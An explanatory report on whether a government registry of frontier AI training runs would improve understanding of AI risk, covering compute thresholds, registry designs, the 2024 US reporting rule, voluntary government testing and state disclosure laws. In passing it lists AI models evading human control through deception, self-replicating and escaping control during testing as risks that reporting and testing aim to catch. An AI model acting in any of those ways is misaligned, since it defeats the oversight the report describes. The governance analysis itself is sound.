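# Would a government registry of frontier AI training runs improve understanding of AI risk?

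## What is a registry of training runs, and what is it meant to reveal?

A registry of training runs is a government record of who is training the largest AI models, how much computing power and data they use, and what the developers' own safety tests found. The law requires developers to supply the entries. The idea reached mainstream policy in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. That July, a group of American and Canadian policy writers called for national registries of large models. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report very large training runs to the US government. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

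Supporters of a registry point out that a small number of companies build the most capable models, and that officials know mostly what those companies choose to tell them about the models. A registry would make some of that disclosure mandatory. How much officials would learn about danger depends a good deal on what companies have to report and when.

### Training a model and counting the operations

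A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer breaks a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This main phase, called pre-training, covers trillions of tokens. Developers usually follow it with further training, called fine-tuning or post-training, on smaller and more selective material, for instance to make the model answer questions helpfully.

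Regulators measure the size of the effort in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. A fair estimate needs only two figures. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive it from the cost of a single token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter (in effect one multiplication and one addition). Working backwards to find each parameter's share of the error takes about twice as many, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

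training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13), multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation for a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission. The 2023 US order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

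| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.8 × 10^9 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters | 4 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| A trillion parameters, all active | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| A trillion parameters, a tenth active | 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

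PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the small model is the Commission's own worked example, and the example's stated total matches the formula. The last row shows why the word "active" matters. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network. Only the active parameters count, because idle ones require no arithmetic, so a model with a very large total parameter count can fall below the American threshold.

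The formula omits some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model about the size of the 400-billion-parameter example, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation, a difference of about 6%.

Another way to count the operations is to multiply the number of processors by the peak speed of each, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors for that model, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak speed. At 40%, such a cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for a leading run.

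Both methods are useful to a registry. A developer can work out the formula before the run begins, so the law can require advance notice. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring it when the developer commits resources to pre-training. The machine count needs no details of the model's design, which developers guard closely, and the company that owns the computers can help check it. Where outsiders have had to guess some of the inputs, the two methods have differed by up to a factor of two. An error of that size would not matter for a model far from a threshold, but halving the trillion-parameter example's 1.2 × 10^26 would put it well under the American threshold.

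### Developers, models and training runs

Registering a developer means recording a legal person's name, its address and who is responsible for it. States have long registered companies this way, partly so that anyone with a claim knows whom to sue. A developer's entry shows who is in the business but very little about what they are building.

A model registry records products. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, describes these registries as central government databases to which developers usually submit a model before its public release. Existing registries differ widely in scope. China's covered algorithms able to sway public opinion, while the EU's covered systems with high-risk uses. What counts as one model is also unclear. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name covered eight models of different sizes, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon,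 Glasser and colleagues, 2024) puts the later total at fifty or more.

A registry of training runs can list a run before there is a finished model to describe, and it can include runs whose models never leave the company. Its entries do not match models one to one, since a developer may derive several models from one run or train a single model over several runs. An entry for a run is also made too early to include test results for the finished model, unless the developer has to add them later.

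The US order's reporting duty applied to training runs, whereas the two best-known registry proposals cover models, so the government would learn of a system later. That delay matters most to people who worry about what happens inside AI laboratories. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It proposes compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for employees who blow the whistle. A registry that first records a model just before release would only partly address the problem.

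Registration is also easily confused with reporting requirements, licensing and liability. A reporting requirement obliges developers to send the government information at set times or after set events. The reports become a registry once someone organizes them so that officials can look up one model or compare many. Licensing makes an activity unlawful without prior permission, which the government can refuse or withdraw. For example, a car's registration records whose car it is, while a driving licence records that the state has judged a person fit to drive. Liability makes a developer pay, through the courts, for harm that its model or conduct has caused. It can exist without a registry, and a registered developer may never incur it.

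Both main proposals would bar the use of unregistered models. A government that can also remove a model from the register has something close to a licensing power.

### The claim of October 2023

In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, published the day after the Biden order came out, the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani assessed how the order would affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They referred to the collected reports as a registry. They thought it unlikely that a compute threshold "or any other predetermined criterion" could effectively anticipate how risky an individual model would be, but that in aggregate the reports could give the government a better understanding of "the landscape of risks". The registry's effects would depend on how the government used it, which might be as a step towards licensing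 or liability, or for purposes more compatible with openness.

Their doubt about individual models applies to compute and to any other test set before someone has examined the model. One reason is that after a developer releases a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it, changing its behaviour a great deal for a small fraction of the original cost, and the altered model does not have to be registered. Developers can also keep models just below a reporting threshold. Narayanan and colleagues expected that if reporting proved a burden, the field might split into frontier models of unlimited size and models just small enough to avoid it.

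One can doubt the threshold and still see value in the reports. A tax office cannot tell from a firm's turnover whether the firm is cheating, but it can learn a lot about the economy from everybody's returns. Similarly, a threshold may be a poor test of danger but still work as a rule for who must file. However, the combined reports cover only the models that the rule requires developers to report. If much of the danger lies in models below the threshold, or in modified copies of open models, they will not reveal it. The value of the reports therefore depends on the threshold more than the claim's wording suggests.

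Narayanan and colleagues make the point about the landscape in one sentence and do not say what a government would see there. Those who have designed registries are more specific.

### From public measurement to compulsory disclosure

Proposals for governments to monitor AI came before the registry proposals. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials relied on occasional meetings with experts. It proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they already do with inflation and road traffic. Officials would track research papers, scores on standard tests, and inputs such as computing power and data, partly for early warning and partly to build technical skill in the public service.

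Apart from some security work, Whittlestone and Clark expected all this to rest on information that was already public. Governments would look at what any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to a company's internal information. To measure compute, they proposed reading researchers' papers about their systems. This works as long as developers publish the figures, but Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report training compute.

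Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, called for privileged access, which the earlier plan did not include. Hadfield was a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI since 2018, Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, and O'Reilly was a technology publisher. Their proposed registry would cover models above a threshold of size and capability set slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the model and data files themselves. A developer who filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties, including at least removal from the register.

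Hadfield and colleagues wanted a registry mainly because nobody could see the whole field. Each company knew its own models but could only guess at its rivals', and the public couldn't find out who was building more powerful ones. A registry would, they argued, help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and bans on biological weapons, and the staff who handled the filings would begin to build expertise within government. Hadfield and colleagues also argued, on grounds of democratic legitimacy, that executives whose legal duty is to shareholders should not be the only people deciding how fast such a technology spreads and what tests should come first.

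A further reason for registration, that it would separate scrupulous developers from troubling ones, is less convincing on its own. They expected that dodging so light a duty would invite scrutiny, but officials can notice that a model is missing from the register only if they hear of it some other way. The proposed duty on customers to check that a model is registered would help with products on the market but do little about a model that its developer never sells.

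### What a developer would have to file

The fullest design came in September 2024, when Hadfield joined Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng to write *AI Model Registries*. McKernon and colleagues gave a registry four purposes:

- to let governments monitor the capabilities and risks of leading models;
- to help them enforce rules, by showing which models a rule covers;
- to provide a basis for new regulation aimed at particular kinds of model;
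- to build technical knowledge and common standards in the public sector.

Monitoring contributes most directly to understanding risk, though expertise may matter as much, because a filing is of little use to an office that cannot interpret it. The other two purposes show how much the registry's value depends on what comes afterwards. McKernon and colleagues kept licensing out of the registry itself and denied that they were offering a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they listed licensing, audits and compulsory off-switches among the measures a registry could make possible. Supporters of registries and those writing in October 2023 agree that a registry could lead to such measures.

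Their example entry rules would admit a model that met any one of four conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 10^14 training tokens, at least 10^12 active parameters, or at least 10^23 FLOP combined with a link to a high-risk field such as biological weapons, nuclear technology or cyberattack. The 400-billion-parameter model from the table above would qualify only with such a link. The trillion-parameter model with all its parameters active would qualify on both compute and size. The token rule adds only models with fewer than about 170 billion active parameters, because a larger model trained on 10^14 tokens would already have passed 10^26 FLOP.

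The high-risk condition partly addresses the doubts of Narayanan and colleagues. A model can meet it because of its training data, or because someone has demonstrated that the model lowers the barrier to entry in a dangerous field. Such a demonstration is evidence about the model itself, though it may come only after the model is in use.

Each entry would contain the following.

| Field | Contents |
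|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number, address and contacts, with the name and market status of each model |
| Openness | Licence terms, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data and source code |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and the average number active in use |
| Training compute | Operations for the initial training and all later training, accurate to within 10% |
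| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to within 5%, and types of data chosen from a list |
| Architecture | General design and notable innovations, without enough detail to copy the model |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters and any cloud provider, without their locations |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and code |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests that the developer ran |
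| Functions | Main purposes in plain language, and other major uses found during development |
| Monitoring after release | Safety indicators, the levels that trigger a response, and the planned response |

McKernon and colleagues include the provenance of training data in their summary, but their detailed recommendation would not at first require developers to disclose the data's sources or copyright status. They feared that companies would fight this requirement and delay the whole registry.

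Evaluation results matter most for understanding risk, but the proposed registry has its weakest requirements for them. Developers would report the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run. McKernon and colleagues saw no good alternative in 2024, because the science of testing frontier models was too immature to support a compulsory standard. As a result, entries from different companies may not be comparable. A developer that ran few tests would have little to report, so a short entry could just as easily mean that a model was barely tested as that it was harmless.

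Under the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, so a company could train a model and use it internally for months without registering it. They decided against an earlier deadline for now because a company cannot report final compute or test results halfway through development, and many experimental models never reach the public. They accepted that a model can do harm before release, if it escapes control during testing or somebody steals its weights, and they thought governments should eventually have insight into development as well. The precedents they cite favour an earlier deadline. American drug makers must register a new drug before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers must register before manufacture.

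After registration, developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates would be a constant burden on companies, while annual updates would leave the record out of date by the end of each year. To reduce the work further, a developer could group related models into a family and submit a full entry only for the most capable one. A later version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the family's best by, say, 20% in size, compute, training data or a specific dangerous capability.

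### Where the threshold belongs

The newest argument for a registry, Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), gives a different basis for the threshold. It takes the word "legibility" from James Scott, who used it for the visibility of people and property that a modern state depends on. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the editorial that introduced the article in the journal *PNAS*, identifies legibility as a theme of the collection on law and AI.

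Hadfield argues that frontier models are hard for a state to understand for three reasons. They have no single use, so a regulator doesn't know where to look. Nobody can predict from a model's design what it will be able to do. And the most advanced models stay inside the companies that made them, so officials can't buy one and take it apart as they could a car or a medical device. The threshold is therefore meant to mark the limit of the state's knowledge rather than the point where risk begins.

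This is a good answer to the first part of the October 2023 claim. If nobody expects the threshold to pick out dangerous models, its failure to do so is no objection to the registry. Much like Narayanan and colleagues, Hadfield hopes that disclosures from every developer who wants to deploy in the country would give government experts a "landscape view" and let them begin to evaluate the effects on society as a whole. The list of disclosures has grown to match this aim, and now expressly includes a developer's safety tests and what it knows about the model's risks.

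A threshold set at the limit of current knowledge has to keep moving, as Hadfield acknowledges. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI models, found that a regulator must either raise a compute threshold over time or deal with a large number of qualifying models. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A list that short suits a small office that wants to question a few companies closely. It is less useful for understanding risk across the field, because the register would not record new models from the growing number of developers who reach what was the frontier a year or two earlier.

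## What did the US federal reporting requirement collect?

The reporting requirement in President Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. In early 2024, officials surveyed the companies building the largest models, and they then proposed making the survey quarterly. President Trump revoked the order before quarterly reporting began, and the public knows only in outline what the companies disclosed. Since then, the federal government has mainly asked developers to volunteer their models for testing, which produces a different kind of information.

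### The order and the law behind it

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce two instructions. One concerned companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples included helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had fitted safeguards. The companies had to give the government information on:

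- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm or fail, and what the company had done in response;
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

The other instruction required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. Officials could have used these reports as a rough check on developers, for example by questioning a company that had an enormous cluster but reported no training plans.

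A president needs a statute to impose such duties on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law to ensure that industry can supply the country's defence. According to the rule Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used that power to survey industries about their employment, supply chains and research.

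BIS reasoned that because makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, the government needed to know how many American companies could supply advanced models. BIS wanted safety results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an enemy might tamper with the model. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

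Critics, including Republicans in Congress, thought the requirement stretched a law about defence supplies to supervise commercial software. In March 2024 a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Its information power is broad, and Congress defined national defence to include homeland security. However, the reports must serve the administration of the Act, and some of the red-teaming questions have little to do with supply. For example, whether a model can copy itself matters to the public even if no arms maker buys the model. BIS answered that such results would help show whether the defence industry needed new investment to counter the danger. That connects the questions to supply, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any dangerous technology. The dispute was still unsettled when the order was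 revoked.

Confidentiality was a more practical difficulty, because the filings would bring together in one office information that competitors and foreign spies would want. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Act already forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This protects companies but also keeps the information from researchers who might have analysed it.

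### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called this a pilot survey. Because officials chose the recipients, they could use the survey to learn more about companies they already knew of, but it was a poor way to find developers they had overlooked.

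That October, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported in one sentence that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. The requirement therefore worked at a basic level, but the announcement did not give the number of companies, name any models, or describe any test results.

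BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for training compute. The order covered plans and computing clusters as well as finished models, so much of what officials received may have concerned what companies owned and intended to build.

### How the quarterly rule would have worked

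BIS published its proposed rule on September 11, 2024, and invited comments for a month. Either of two activities would trigger a duty to report:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, on a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS counted operations the same way as the usual formula for training compute. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

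The two main thresholds fit together. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. The time it needs for a run of 10^26 operations is therefore:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At 20% of peak speed the same run takes 58 days, and at 60% it takes 19. A cluster at the hardware threshold would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, roughly six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A cluster the size of Meta's would fall below that threshold, but it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six months. Its operator would then have to report the run. With both thresholds, officials would learn of hardware capable of a fast run and of any slower run on smaller hardware.

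The timetable mattered because a large run can take less than three months. Companies would have filed by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each time listing their plans for the following six months. A company planning to start a 29-day run on August 1 would have had to include it in its April notice. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to respond, so officials could have had the answers by late May. If companies had reported only past activity, officials would first have learned of the run in October, about six weeks after it ended.

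A determined company could still have finished a training run before reporting it. If it decided on the run just after filing in July, it could have finished by late August and told BIS in October. The rule relied on companies to report their plans honestly, and those plans could change between filings.

BIS had to ask about the four subjects named in the order but could also ask about others. Companies had 14 days to correct a filing that BIS found incomplete. They had seven days to clarify an answer and could ask for more time to do so. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

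With regular filing, BIS could also collect test results, which don't exist at the start of a run. It could ask about the company's plans in spring and the finished model's red-team results in winter. The rule would have covered more of the companies' internal work than the pre-release registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed in the same month, and could have included models that the companies never released.

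However, the federal requirement was no stricter about testing than their design. Officials wanted red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but the proposed rule set no common test for any of them.

BIS estimated that reporting would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had filed, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's work. This is trivial for companies that can afford such clusters, which weakens the objection that reporting alone would hold back development. The estimate excludes any losses from a leak, which the companies had more reason to fear.

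The rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report. BIS could have learned a lot about the largest American projects, but it would have needed other sources for the rest of the world.

### What became of the rule and the data

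The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so no company ever had to file a quarterly notice. The revocation ended the testing and reporting requirements described in Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised the repeal.

It is unclear what happened to the survey answers. Revoking the order did not lift the Act's ban on publication, so it did not give anyone outside government access to them. Commerce's two announcements in 2024 included no aggregate results, such as how many large runs companies were planning or how many companies had tested for biological risk.

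The closest thing to a finding is the proposed rule's statement that the compute threshold exceeded virtually all models in use. BIS had already completed its compulsory survey, but it supported this statement by citing public tracking of large models by Epoch AI, an outside research group. This was the one published point where the survey could have shown its value, though BIS may have left the answers out because it had to keep them confidential. Officials may have learned a great deal from the survey, but outsiders cannot judge, so it is weak evidence either way on whether collected reports help a government understand the risks.

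### Testing by agreement

While BIS was collecting reports, another part of Commerce, the US AI Safety Institute, began testing models directly. It signed agreements with two leading developers in 2024, and by that October it had finished testing one new model before its release. The Trump administration continued this work and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

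OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign up to the voluntary testing programme, and Tech Jack Solutions lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as later additions. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta still hadn't joined in June 2026, when the White House was publicly urging it to. A reporting requirement would not have given Meta a choice. Under a voluntary system, a company's absence shows only that it hasn't agreed to take part.

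On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that added national security agencies to this arrangement. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version had a review period of 90 days, which the final order cut to 30. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models".
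2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. The order also bars using this section to create any mandatory licensing or advance clearance. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that developers still decide when to release their models.

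In one respect, this design addresses Narayanan and colleagues' doubts about predetermined criteria better than Biden's did, because officials measure what a model can do. But they measure its cyber ability, and the order has no equivalent benchmark for biological or other dangers.

OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Officials completed the detailed framework by early August and explained it to invited companies. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), attendees agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

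Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the government must store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public versions.

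That last request is sensible because a test of an early version may reveal little about the product people will use. But it means officials learn about a model only after the developer has spent the money and has customers waiting. Under BIS's rule, they could have known about the training run before it started.

The administration has a stronger case for hiding the benchmark than the framework. Published cyber tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. But the order did not classify the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) defended withholding it only by saying that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the decision left uninvited companies, researchers and allied governments guessing.

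In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, except where confidentiality or national security required withholding parts of it. Signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from the progressive group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which usually campaigns for less regulation. They argued that a process known only to the largest companies could favour those companies over smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it before writing laws. They also warned that the arrangement gave the government power to restrict public access to models. The June order gives officials no such formal power, but a company that depends on government goodwill may not feel entirely free to refuse a request for delay.

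A freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project led to an agreement with the administration in September. But by around the end of October, the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The position in December 2026

In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending on February 12, 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers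 on the security of computer systems and essential services, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a new reporting system through which AI companies give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate delayed notification. But its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Without a legal duty to report, whether companies give early warning depends on how much they want to avoid displeasing the administration.

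The testing centre is in a weak position. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of Commerce. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from such a partnership.

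### What testing and reporting each reveal

| | Proposed BIS rule, 2024 | Commerce testing agreements | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Agreement with the developer | Designation based on cyber ability |
| Timing | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
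| What officials receive | Plans, security measures, hardware and the developer's test results | Access to the model | Access to the model |
| Main omissions | Runs below the threshold, developers outside US jurisdiction | Developers that have not signed | Open models, developers that stay out |

Officials with access to a model can ask questions that its developer never thought of or preferred not to ask. They can give several companies' models the same test and compare the results, which is difficult when each company tests in its own way. Government testers can also use classified knowledge, for example about weaknesses in military networks, that a company's staff may not be allowed to see. If a developer says its safeguards prevent a certain kind of misuse, the testers can try to get past them.

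Thirty days is a short time to test a model for dangerous abilities. Failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one, because someone with more time or a better technique might find it later. Testing also takes skilled people, so a small centre can examine only a few models closely.

Even unlimited testing would miss much of what BIS wanted to know. A tester cannot learn from questioning a finished model where its weights are stored, how many clusters the company owns or what the company plans to train next. The framework also doesn't guarantee access to a model that a company keeps for its own use, because the review period is tied to a planned release. The developer may raise such a model with the government but doesn't have to.

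Reports would help officials decide where to use their limited testing capacity. Notice of a large run planned for August, for instance, would give them time to find specialists and ask for access. They could then run tests to check what the developer had reported. The planned incident system could add information about failures that neither reports nor tests had anticipated, but only after they occurred. To learn about a training run in advance, officials now depend on what developers choose to tell them, public sources, or the state and foreign laws that require disclosure.

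## Which laws require registration or notification today?

Three American states, the European Union and China now have laws that require AI developers to register or to tell officials about their models. New York and Illinois register companies. The EU and China record models, or the services built on them. California collects reports from developers but has no register. None of the five keeps a record of training runs, although under the EU's rule officials can learn of a large model while it is still training.

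### Registering the company

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

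In New York, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would therefore not have to register in New York, however much computing power it used. New York also exempts universities doing academic research.

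The disclosure statement gives the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three people officials can contact. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it only has to list owners of 50% or more, so a developer may disclose less about its owners after going public.

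The information required by the statute does not include models, computing power or test results. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or a model is transferred to a new owner. Between renewals, a company could complete several large training runs without updating its statement.

Officials could learn from New York's register that a company had started its first training run intended to pass the threshold, but they would learn nothing about its later runs. The law counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold, so a company large enough to register needs an entry when it starts its first run of that size.

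New York officials could ask for more information without a new statute. The disclosure statement must contain whatever information the oversight office requires, and the office may consider additional reporting rules that promote safety and transparency. Those powers might be broad enough to let it ask about training runs, though a developer could argue that such a rule exceeds what the legislature intended.

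The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

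A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million the first time a company fails to submit a required document and up to $3 million each time after that. A missing disclosure statement may count as such a failure.

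Illinois will start registering companies on the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, in early July 2026. The engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a fee. As in New York, a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file.

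### What developers report about their models

California set the pattern for the states' other requirements with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of it. Under all three laws, a large frontier developer must produce:

- a public safety framework, reviewed at least once a year, describing how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
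- a public transparency report, due by the time it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models;
- a confidential report of each critical safety incident.

Frontier developers with less revenue must report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, which covers details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. In New York, however, the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers.

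The laws use compute to decide whom they cover, but they don't require any of these documents to state how much compute a model took, how many parameters it has or how much data it was trained on. On these points they collect much less than the registry McKernon and colleagues designed would, or than BIS could have requested under its proposed rule.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes California and New York as requiring identical frameworks and transparency reports. But the wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework that satisfied California might therefore be open to challenge in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes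 that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three.

The quarterly summaries come closest to the information BIS wanted, because they can cover models the public has never seen. But, like the proposed federal rule, the laws don't prescribe any tests, and each requires only a summary of "any assessment" the company has made. California also lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change.

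### Which incidents count

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

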